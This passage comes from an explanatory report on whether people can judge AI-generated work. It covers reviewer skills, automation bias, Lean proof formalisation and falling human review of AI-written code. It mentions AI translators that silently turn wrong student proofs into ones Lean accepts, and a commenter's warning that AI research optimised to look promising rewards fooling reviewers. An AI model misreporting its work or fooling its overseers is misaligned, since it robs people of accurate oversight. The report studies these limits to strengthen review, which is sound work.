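Anthropic (2026) examined how people treat AI-made artefacts in its AI Fluency Index. It took 9,830 conversations from its website Claude.ai during one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges between the user and Claude. A Claude model classified each conversation for 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations (12.3%), Claude made an artefact such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users behaved differently in these:

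| What the user did | Difference from conversations without artefacts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Iterated on earlier responses | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |

In artefact conversations, people put more work into directing Claude and, as far as Anthropic could see, less into evaluating the result. A lack of iteration doesn't explain the drop in evaluation, because these conversations had more of it, and across the whole sample, users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations with iteration.

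Anthropic offers several explanations. Users may have treated the artefacts as finished because they looked finished. They may also have asked for artefacts mostly in tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a web page. Or they may have checked the work where Anthropic could not see it, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

The findings are correlational, and the classifier recorded each behaviour only as present or absent. The users were probably early adopters who were already comfortable with AI. The main limitation is that the index measures visible behaviour rather than how hard the work is to judge. People might question an artefact less because judging it is so hard that they give up, or because they can open it and see that it works.

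### Feedback on prompts and reviews

Reviewing AI output is harder to learn than prompting because reviewers get less immediate feedback on their mistakes. A user who asks for a summary in German and gets one in English sees the problem immediately, so she can change the prompt, try again and gradually learn what works. If she approves a report with a wrong percentage, she may not find out for months, if ever. Tankelevitch and colleagues point out that a reviewer typically needs an objective measure, such as the number of errors she correctly detected, to adjust her confidence. For many artefacts, even an ordinary email, such a measure is hard to define.

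The contrast is weaker when a prompt leaves something out. The teacher who bought aquarium tickets through an AI agent did not discover what was missing from her request until she arrived. Even when a result is visibly bad, the user may not know whether the prompt was vague, the system is poor at the task, or the same prompt would produce a better result on another try.

Missed flaws can also be found quickly if somebody keeps looking, though few people audit a report after they have accepted it. OpenAI withdrew its three manuscripts within a day, but accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

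### The objection that checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes seconds. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that a computer cannot solve all of these problems quickly.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, used this as the model for a much broader claim, that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. For example, football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and companies assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and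 Leike hoped that AI systems could do much of this research while people evaluated the results.

Leike's most detailed example is NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A paper typically takes over 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. He adds that if alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else to use the solution.

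Even if he is right about all of this, it doesn't show that judging is easier than prompting. He compares judging an artefact with producing it, but here an AI system produces it. Suppose the gym manager would need two days to do the analysis herself, an hour to check the AI system's version and a minute to write the prompt. Checking would be much easier than doing the analysis, but still much harder than writing the prompt.

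The comparison with NP also works poorly for most artefacts. Anyone can check the answer to 83 × 97 because it has an exact test. The manager has no such test for whether the emails reduced cancellations. She may be able to confirm a flaw quickly if someone shows it to her, but to approve the report she has to satisfy herself that it contains no serious flaws.

Much of the 77% agreement could be due to chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5% of the decisions, because both would reject most papers. Committees can also agree because they missed the same error.

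Leike gives several exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone else forged it. Shoppers can't judge nutritional supplements without expensive laboratory equipment, so the market is often full of poor products. He also thinks that if a reviewer can't safely run a program, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in it.

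A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that if developers optimise AI research for what looks promising to reviewers, they also reward research that fools reviewers. Another commenter, on *Note on something from the superalignment section*, suspects that people think they are good at judging papers because they remember rightly dismissing terrible ones. But recognising terrible papers doesn't show that they can tell an adequate paper from an excellent one.

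### What a proof checker leaves to people

Machine-checked proofs are the most favourable case for Leike's view. Lean checks every step, so the check doesn't become less reliable in a long proof, as it can when a human reader tires or when a small chance of error at each step compounds. Checking can also be much faster than discovery. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Mint reports that its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it.

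But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what the mathematician meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which has been an open conjecture for centuries. By mistake, the formal version covers only even numbers that are both above 2 and below 2. No such numbers exist, so there can be no counterexample, and Lean will accept a very short proof. Mathematicians call such a statement vacuous.

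People who build systems for translating mathematics into Lean take this risk seriously. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), the instructions to the AI system describe a wrong or vacuous statement as the most common failure in such work. *AIProver* (2026) has its system compare the formal theorem with the English clause by clause, then look for anything in the formal version that isn't in the English. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) counts a faithful statement as progress even if it still lacks a proof, but requires an unfaithful statement to be removed even if it has been proved.

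Experts make these mistakes too. Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months, and a team with experience of both the mathematics and Lean reviewed each one in depth. AI models then audited the statements and found mistakes in the team's translations of 11 papers, or 22%. In another seven, the published theorem lacked a necessary assumption. One of these theorems sets an upper limit on a probability, and that limit is a multiple of a logarithm. If the number inside the logarithm is 1, the limit is zero, even when the probability is positive. The missing condition was that the number is at least 2.

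Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and the team fixed the mistakes before publishing the dataset. FormalConjectures, a larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations by October 2026.

After Browning and colleagues released their statements in August, other groups submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them in less than seven weeks. This is only roughly comparable to the team's ten months, because the team also had to add missing definitions to Lean's library, and the other groups used different amounts of computing power and human help. The comparison still suggests that stating a theorem exactly can be a large part of the work.

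#### A valid proof of a different argument

A reader may also want to know whether the written explanation is correct, which Lean may not have checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that they don't match. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. For another estimate, the Lean code reaches a different formula by a different argument.

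The researchers show how this can happen with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. Their proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the researchers' original argument was wrong.

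Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided the formal statement is right, but anyone who wants to learn the method from the paper still has to check the paper.

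Silent corrections are a particular problem for anyone looking for mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). The unfaithful translations had two main causes. Lean rejected some of the students' mistakes, so the system revised those steps until Lean accepted them. Other steps were vague, trivial or not really claims, and the system turned them into stronger claims than the students seemed to mean.

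Bastounis and colleagues also present a theorem that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this for every case. The theorem gives a reason to doubt that an automatic translator could ever remove the need for human judgement entirely. It is also about resolving every possible case, so it doesn't imply that mathematicians can't read each other's papers.

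### Prompting is hard too

In 2023, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues asked people who were not AI experts to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. As Tankelevitch and colleagues describe the study, the participants struggled to get started. They expected the chatbot to have human abilities it lacked, but sometimes also underestimated it. They drew firm conclusions from a few attempts, and they avoided some effective kinds of prompt even after an interviewer showed them that these worked.

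The study is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones people were learning to use in 2023, but the difficulty remains. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, published in 2026, calls for work on the gulf of envisioning, both to improve how models understand users and to give people other ways to instruct them.

Much of the difficulty of prompting is difficulty in judging outputs. People usually improve a prompt by looking at what it produced, deciding what is wrong and trying again. The participants who drew firm conclusions from a few attempts misjudged what those outputs showed. A poor prompt also makes more work for the reviewer because it leaves more decisions open. So the difficulty of prompting doesn't show that judging is easier.

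### Whether specifying and judging are one skill

The gym manager didn't know that an analysis could count paused members in two ways, so she didn't mention it in the prompt or look for it in the report. When writing the prompt and judging the output both require the same knowledge, and a person lacks it, it makes little sense to ask which is harder.

Subramonyam and colleagues would expect this, because they think the same intentions guide both the prompt and the evaluation. The two also overlap in formal mathematics, where a Lean statement is a specification for whoever has to prove it and an output for whoever has to check the translation. In the 11 mistranslations that Browning and colleagues found, the specification was wrong and review then failed to catch the error.

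The knowledge needed to write a prompt only partly overlaps with the knowledge needed to judge the output. The manager could write a careful prompt that settles how to treat paused members, price changes and missing dates, but be unable to tell whether the code follows her instructions. She might also know what question she wants to answer without knowing enough statistics to see that the method can't answer it. Some of what she needs to know to judge the output depends on how the AI system does the work, which she can't anticipate in the prompt.

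### When judging is harder

None of this evidence measures prompting and judging on the same scale. A direct test would have the same people write prompts and judge the results for the same tasks. It would compare how long they spent on each activity and how often prompting mistakes and judging mistakes left them with an unsuitable artefact.

Until someone runs such a test, the best-supported claim is that judging is likely to be harder than prompting when the prompt is short, the decisions it leaves open matter to the user, and she has no independent way to check the result. Judging is harder still when the work is outside her field. For example, a user with no legal training can ask for a contract in one sentence without being able to tell whether its clauses are enforceable.

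Prompting can be harder than judging the output when people recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. Someone who needs a logo may spend an hour writing ten prompts but take only a second to reject each result. Neither task is hard if any adequate logo will do.

An exact test, such as a proof checker, makes the result much easier to judge, but somebody first has to write down what the test should establish. Even experts can find this difficult for a theorem in a leading journal. There may be no exact test for the gym manager's question about her emails, in which case she has to judge the report herself.

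## What a competent reviewer has to know and do

Reviewing a piece of work takes several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. A short program is enough to distinguish these abilities.

Suppose the gym manager decides to track cancellations herself. She asks an AI system for a program that reads her spreadsheet and prints the cancellation rate for each month. The system writes a 15-line program that counts the memberships that ended each month and divides that count by the number of members on the month's last day. The program runs without an error and prints plausible percentages.

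### Six abilities and one short program

She needs to know the conventions of the field. Businesses usually calculate a month's cancellation rate by dividing the customers they lost by the number they had at the start of the month, but this program divides by the number at the end. If the chain starts January with 2,000 members, gains 400 and loses 100, the usual rate is 5.0% (100 ÷ 2,000), while the program prints 4.3% (100 ÷ 2,300). The gap is widest in months when most people join, so January looks better than it was. Someone who has never worked with cancellation rates would see nothing wrong with the program's calculation.

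Writing down what she expects before she runs the program also helps. She knows that January's new members tend to give up in February, so she expects the rate to peak then. The program puts the peak in March. If she had seen the output first, she could easily have explained a March peak (the evenings get lighter and people exercise outdoors). Because she has already written down February, she has to find out whether she or the program is wrong.

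For that she needs a mental model of the program, an idea of how it works that is good enough to predict what it will do. She can build one by following a single member through the code. Suppose he gives notice on 10 February and his membership ends on 10 March. The program uses the end date, so it counts him as leaving in March. That would suit an accountant who wants to know when the income stopped, but the manager wants to know when people decide to leave. The program counts many February decisions in March, the month she started her reminder emails.

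Then she has to choose a check that the program could fail. Running it again would only print the same numbers, so she would do better to invent a spreadsheet small enough to work out the answer by hand. In it, four people belong to the gym on 1 May. One of them leaves during the month, and a fifth person joins on 3 May and leaves on 20 May. She expects 25%, because one of the four original members left. The program counts two departures, divides by the three people who remain, and prints 67%.

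The value of a check depends on how often a faulty program would pass it. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a program is faulty, and that a sound program would always pass. If a faulty program would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a fault only to about 18%. If a faulty program would pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%.

None of this will alert her to a case that the program ignores and she hasn't thought of. To find such cases, she has to list the ways a gym membership can end, without looking at the code. A member can cancel, his card can expire, or he can move to another of the chain's gyms, which closes one membership and opens another. The program counts the move as a cancellation, although the chain hasn't lost a member. She can list alternative measures in the same way, such as the share of each month's joiners who are still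 members six months later, and ask whether any of them would change her mind about the emails.

Last, she has to notice when she doesn't know enough to judge the work. Once she has corrected the program, she can confirm that the rate fell after March, but she doesn't know how much it varies by chance from month to month. One sign of this is that she can't say what result would have surprised her, or can't think of a check that the work might fail. More careful reading won't help her then, and she should ask a statistician.

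### Checking and being able to judge

Many people say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The survey included an open question about whether, why and how people check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 13% said they always do. The other 613 gave no usable answer or did not see the question, so the 75% doesn't describe the whole public.

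The answers also show how and when people check. A quarter compared the output with other sources, such as websites they found through a search engine. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for suspicion will skip the check when the errors are hard to spot. The gym manager, for example, would have no reason to suspect the 4.3% figure. Some of those who don't check said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time.

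Fan and Liu (2026) found a similar willingness to check AI output in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, a survey of 313 university students in China, 91.6% of whom agreed that they verify it. Asked how their skills had grown since they started using AI, 89.1% said they had become more efficient, but only 74.4% said they had become better at evaluating whether output was accurate.

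That comparison is suggestive at best, because the verification question was about a current habit and the accuracy question was about a change. A student who was a good judge from the start could truthfully report no improvement. Both surveys also rely on self-reports. In the AI Fluency Index, which looked at behaviour, users visibly checked facts less often when Claude had made an artefact.

Fan and Liu's interviews with 18 of the students are more informative, because they show how a check can fall short. One student had received invented references and now asks the AI system for a link to each paper to confirm that it exists. This will catch an invented paper, but not a real paper that the system has misdescribed. Another treated agreement between different AI responses as a check, though two systems can easily make the same mistake. A third had accepted a wrong answer about the unfamiliar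 subject of tax law, and concluded that judging AI output depends on understanding the field.

A fourth student admitted that their judgement was "not yet that strong" and went to authoritative sources for data and citations. This student may be a better reviewer than a more confident one, at least for facts that can be looked up.

People who check AI output more do seem to judge it somewhat better. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item questionnaire on whether people tend to verify AI output, want to know how AI models work and fail, and reflect on the consequences of relying on them. In the last of their six studies, people with higher scores used more kinds of checks and were more accurate at judging whether a chatbot's claims were true. However, the questionnaire measures habits and motives, and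 the result is a correlation, which could arise because people who already know a lot both check more and judge better.

### How well people understand code they did not write

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people form a mental model of code when an AI system writes it. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. No group worked without AI.

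The agent users finished sooner, and their games met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered up to 12 questions about their own code without being able to open it. The researchers had not told them to expect the questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
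| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so agent users could barely recognise the code they had submitted. This is less serious than it sounds, because people naturally remember what they have typed, and a reviewer can reread code instead of recognising it from memory. The third row is more worrying, because the students often could not say what a snippet was for even with it in front of them.

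The fourth question comes closest to testing a mental model because it asks for a prediction, and the two groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding the code.

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their games, for example by adding a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this, so nobody could hand over the coding. The groups did about equally well, which Balepur and colleagues attribute to two effects that nearly cancelled out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they estimate that agent users gained about 0.18 from starting with better code and lost about 0.20 from understanding it less. Both estimates come from a statistical model, because the researchers could assign the assistants at random but not the students' levels of understanding.

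With the agent, students who knew little about web development submitted games as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but understood their games less well. Good work is therefore poor evidence that the person who submitted it could have reviewed it. The students were partly aware of how well they understood their games, since their own ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores. Agent users rated their understanding lower, though they still preferred the agent.

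Careful review was associated with better understanding. The seven agent users who accepted changes file by file at least some of the time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who sometimes accepted changes just by typing the next prompt averaged 62%. But the careful students had also done better on a web development quiz beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%.

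#### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn from work they do with an AI system. They recruited 52 developers, mostly junior, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the developers knew. Half the developers had an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

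Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding, which they consider the most important skills for overseeing AI-written code. Debugging means finding and explaining errors. Code reading is much the same as building a mental model, and conceptual understanding lets a developer tell whether code uses the library as its designers intended. The quiz didn't test code writing, partly because a web search or an AI query can easily fix syntax mistakes.

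The developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, though its chart shows the second figure closer to 65%. The gap was largest on debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and grouped the developers by how they had used the assistant:

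| How they used AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
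| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the developers who had no AI. Those who relied on the assistant for debugging scored lowest and were the slowest. However, the groups are very small, and the developers chose how they worked, so the more motivated or capable ones may have chosen the better methods.

### How relying on AI can weaken reviewing

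These findings suggest that delegating code gives a developer a reason to delegate the checking too. She runs into fewer errors when she delegates, so she gets less practice at resolving them and becomes worse at finding the errors in the next piece of AI-written code.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of the loop than for others. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers without AI ran into more errors, and the researchers think that resolving those errors taught them to debug. It is reasonable to infer that someone who does badly on debugging questions will miss more bugs in a review, but the experiment did not test this, since nobody in it went on to review AI-written code.

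Failing to learn a skill is also different from losing one. The developers were new to Trio, and neither study lasted longer than about two hours, so we can't tell from these experiments whether an experienced programmer who starts delegating would slowly lose her skills or keep them.

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better while practising but worse in the exam, when they no longer had it. A version with safeguards largely avoided the harm. The participants were again people who were still learning.

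Confidence may also affect how critically people review AI output. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they used AI at work. The main result, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), a news report on the survey, was that workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while workers with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

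If delegating makes people less sure of themselves, they may question the output less, and so delegate more. But someone who has seen an AI system handle the same routine task correctly a hundred times has good reason to trust it and check its work less closely. Lee and colleagues also asked people how much critical thinking they had done, which doesn't show whether they caught any errors.

One of Balepur and colleagues' students asked why they should learn all this if the AI could build the thing anyway. That question is fair for a game that nobody will maintain, but less so when someone has to answer for the result. The seven developers who used AI only to ask about concepts also show that people can use it without learning much less.

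### How far expertise helps

Dang and Nguyen use "judgement burden" to mean the expertise and effort a learner needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output. They argue that it falls most heavily on people who know least. They cite an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor. The stronger entrepreneurs did better as a result and the weaker ones did worse. Both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on.

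In Dang and Nguyen's own study, a teaching assistant checked AI-generated study materials before first-year economics students received them, so the students didn't have to. Dang and Nguyen estimate that access to the materials raised exam marks by 2.34 out of 50, and that about three-quarters of the gain came from the lowest fifth of marks. This fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because they compared checked materials with no materials, and unchecked ones might have helped the weaker students too.

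Expertise is clearly not enough, since most of the doctors in the earlier simulation failed to correct the errors in AI-drafted messages about their own field. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what expertise can add. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for the NeurIPS conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

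The agents had done the engineering well. They fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers were impressed with their searches of the literature. The objections were mostly about judgement:

- The paper on the personas that language models adopt used character traits that looked hand-picked, a measure that might be circular, and a small set of training data with little justification. David Africa, an author of the original, thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results.
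- The other paper was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is used to. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen called this "proof by example". He also found no original positive contribution.
- Both reviewers complained that the writing made it hard to tell what mattered.

The second paper's main fault is that it has too few experiments to support its conclusion. A reader could verify every number in the paper without discovering this.

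AI reviewers had raised many of the same points. The agent's own final review of the personas paper, for instance, described the traits as hand-picked. But the review listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agent treated them as about equally important, while the human experts could tell which flaws were fatal. The agent responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats when the study needed a different design.

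Weighing flaws is therefore a separate skill from finding them. The gym manager needs it too, because counting February's decisions in March could reverse her conclusion about the emails, while dividing by the wrong month-end figure would probably matter much less. If she has time to fix only one, she should fix the dates.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and they may have preferred the approach they had already taken to the same questions. There was no answer key, so their hit rate is unknown. They were also better prepared than most reviewers of AI output will be, since they had spent months on those questions and had a detailed idea of what a good answer would look like.

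### Whether training helps

Students seem to want training. Fan and Liu received 83 usable suggestions about what universities should do, and 41 were requests for practical instruction or guidance on using AI. Only nine included learning to evaluate and verify its output.

Fan and Liu did not test any such training. Lau and colleagues measured habits that people already had, and Shen and Tamkin varied access to AI, not instruction in reviewing it. None of them trained one group of reviewers and compared the number of flaws they caught with the number an untrained group caught, so their results can't settle whether training reviewers this way would improve detection.

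A trial of that kind would also have to count false alarms. Suppose a course teaches reviewers to be suspicious, and their hit rate rises from 60% to 80% while their false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 24%. Their d′ is about 1.5 before and after, so the course has made them more likely to report an error without improving their ability to tell errors from correct work.

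## Human review when output outgrows the time to read it

A reviewer can have all the skills she needs and still lack the time to use them. Suppose the gym manager now has the AI system write a report on each of the chain's 20 gyms every Monday. Checking one report properly takes her half an hour, so checking all 20 would take ten hours, but she has only two. She reads four reports closely, skims the rest and approves all 20.

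The chain now has a record of 20 approvals, but she inspected only four reports. If her accountants asked, she might not be able to explain how even those four treat members who move between gyms.

People often use "oversight" to mean approval, inspection or understanding. An approval shows only that someone accepted the work. Inspection means that a reviewer looked closely enough that a flaw could have changed her decision. Understanding means that she can explain what the work does, why it does it that way and when it would go wrong. Approvals are easy to count, but an inspection leaves a record only if the reviewer writes something down, and nobody can tell how well she understood the work without asking her.

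AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looks at how Anthropic measures the automation of its own research. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. This definition doesn't require the person to understand the output. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

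### Automation bias, vigilance and rare flaws

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before anyone reviewed AI-written code. One of their main findings is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking things yourself. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The gauges were always accurate, but the aid occasionally failed.

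Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it didn't flag, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same events. The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed about 65% of those recommendations. An AI reviewer that reports "no problems found" could have the same effect on a person who would otherwise have read the code.

Attention also fades over time. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and reported its rare double jumps. They missed about 15% of these in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

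Rare flaws are harder to find even in a short session. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and his colleagues later concluded that people had mostly become quicker to answer "nothing there", without getting worse at telling a tool from clutter. Similarly, the reviewer in the earlier example raised her threshold when a better model produced fewer flaws.

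Reading a report is more varied than watching a dial, and a reviewer can take a break or go back a page, so we can't use these experiments to predict how many flaws the gym manager will miss. But they give reason to expect she will miss more if an AI checker has already passed the reports, if she reads them without a break, or if the last hundred were fine.

### The tasks that automation leaves to people

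The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are badly placed to supervise machines that have taken over their jobs. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers had begun to control processes that operators used to run by hand. Designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the operators with the rest, which usually meant watching the system and taking over when it failed.

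Taking over from the computer requires skill, which fades without practice. It also requires knowing what the plant is currently doing. An operator who runs the plant by hand learns this as she works, but one who has only been watching has to work it out during an emergency. The failures she has to handle are also likely to be unusual, because the computer deals with the ordinary problems.

Bainbridge cited research on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators must also check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If it processes more information than they can, and does so faster, they can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

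She also noticed that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the process by running it themselves. Later operators wouldn't have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which least often need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

Her argument only partly applies to AI-generated work. A plant keeps running while the operator thinks, but a report stays the same until the gym manager has time to review it. The manager can rerun an analysis or ask a statistician next week, but she loses much of that advantage if 20 more reports arrive every Monday.

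### What code repositories show about review

Software projects keep public records of who reviewed each change and what they wrote, so researchers can see how review responds to volume. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before the coding agents they could detect were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. Between those periods, the number of lines of code the median regular contributor submitted each quarter rose from about 6,300 to about 17,700, or 2.83 times as many.

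A change counted as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. About 80% of changes with no sign of AI use met that standard throughout. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

That 8.1-point gap depends on the averaging method. It comes from pooling all the changes, so the repositories with the most changes count most. When Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors, the gap disappeared. It may therefore come from a few very busy projects rather than a general habit of approving AI-written code with little scrutiny.

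The fall in comments is more consistent. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Those other changes probably include a lot of AI-written code too, because many tools leave no trace that the researchers could detect.

The rate per line can fall even if reviewers write as many comments in total. The same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code would lower the rate to 35% of what it was. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers may have been spreading about the same amount of attention over much more code. AI-written code may also be wordier, which would lower the rate even if reviewers were just as thorough.

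Review was least common for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but the rate later fell below 30%. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40%. The accounts' share of merged changes rose from 4.7% at the start to 15.2% by the second quarter of 2026. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone, so the accounts may not all have used AI.

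#### What reviewers write

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people say when they review AI-written changes. It compared 9,616 changes by AI agents with 5,574 by people in the same popular repositories. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones.

Their comments differed much more. Instructions to an AI agent (such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure") or to other automated tools made up 34.5% of human comments on AI-written changes, compared with only 6.4% on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues class these comments as non-evaluative because they tell a tool what to do without assessing the code.

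Someone who tells an agent to fix a function may still have read the function carefully and found the fault. The remaining comments aren't all evaluations. The researchers counted both detailed criticism and remarks such as "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") as human review, because they couldn't reliably separate the two.

They also counted any change without comments as unreviewed, which partly explains why they found so much less human review than Bodkin and colleagues did. Silent approvals seem to be very common. After excluding the 42 busiest accounts, Bodkin and colleagues found that people had left comments on particular lines in only 20 to 26% of changes. A reviewer who approves silently may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may not have opened the file.

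#### A trend in the other direction

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. Developers may have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then started to treat it like anyone else's.

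But this result depends on whether a developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it counts as an independent reviewer or as an author approving her own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes receive more independent review than people's if she counts as a reviewer, and less if she counts as an author. The person who invoked the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of the agent-written changes.

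Both ways of counting are reasonable, because she didn't write the code but did choose the task. If she forgot to mention something in the prompt, she may also overlook it in the result, as the gym manager did with her paused members.

### A company that doubled its output

If thinner review let many more bad changes through, we would expect more changes to fail after being merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company where this could be checked. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of changes they merged by using AI.

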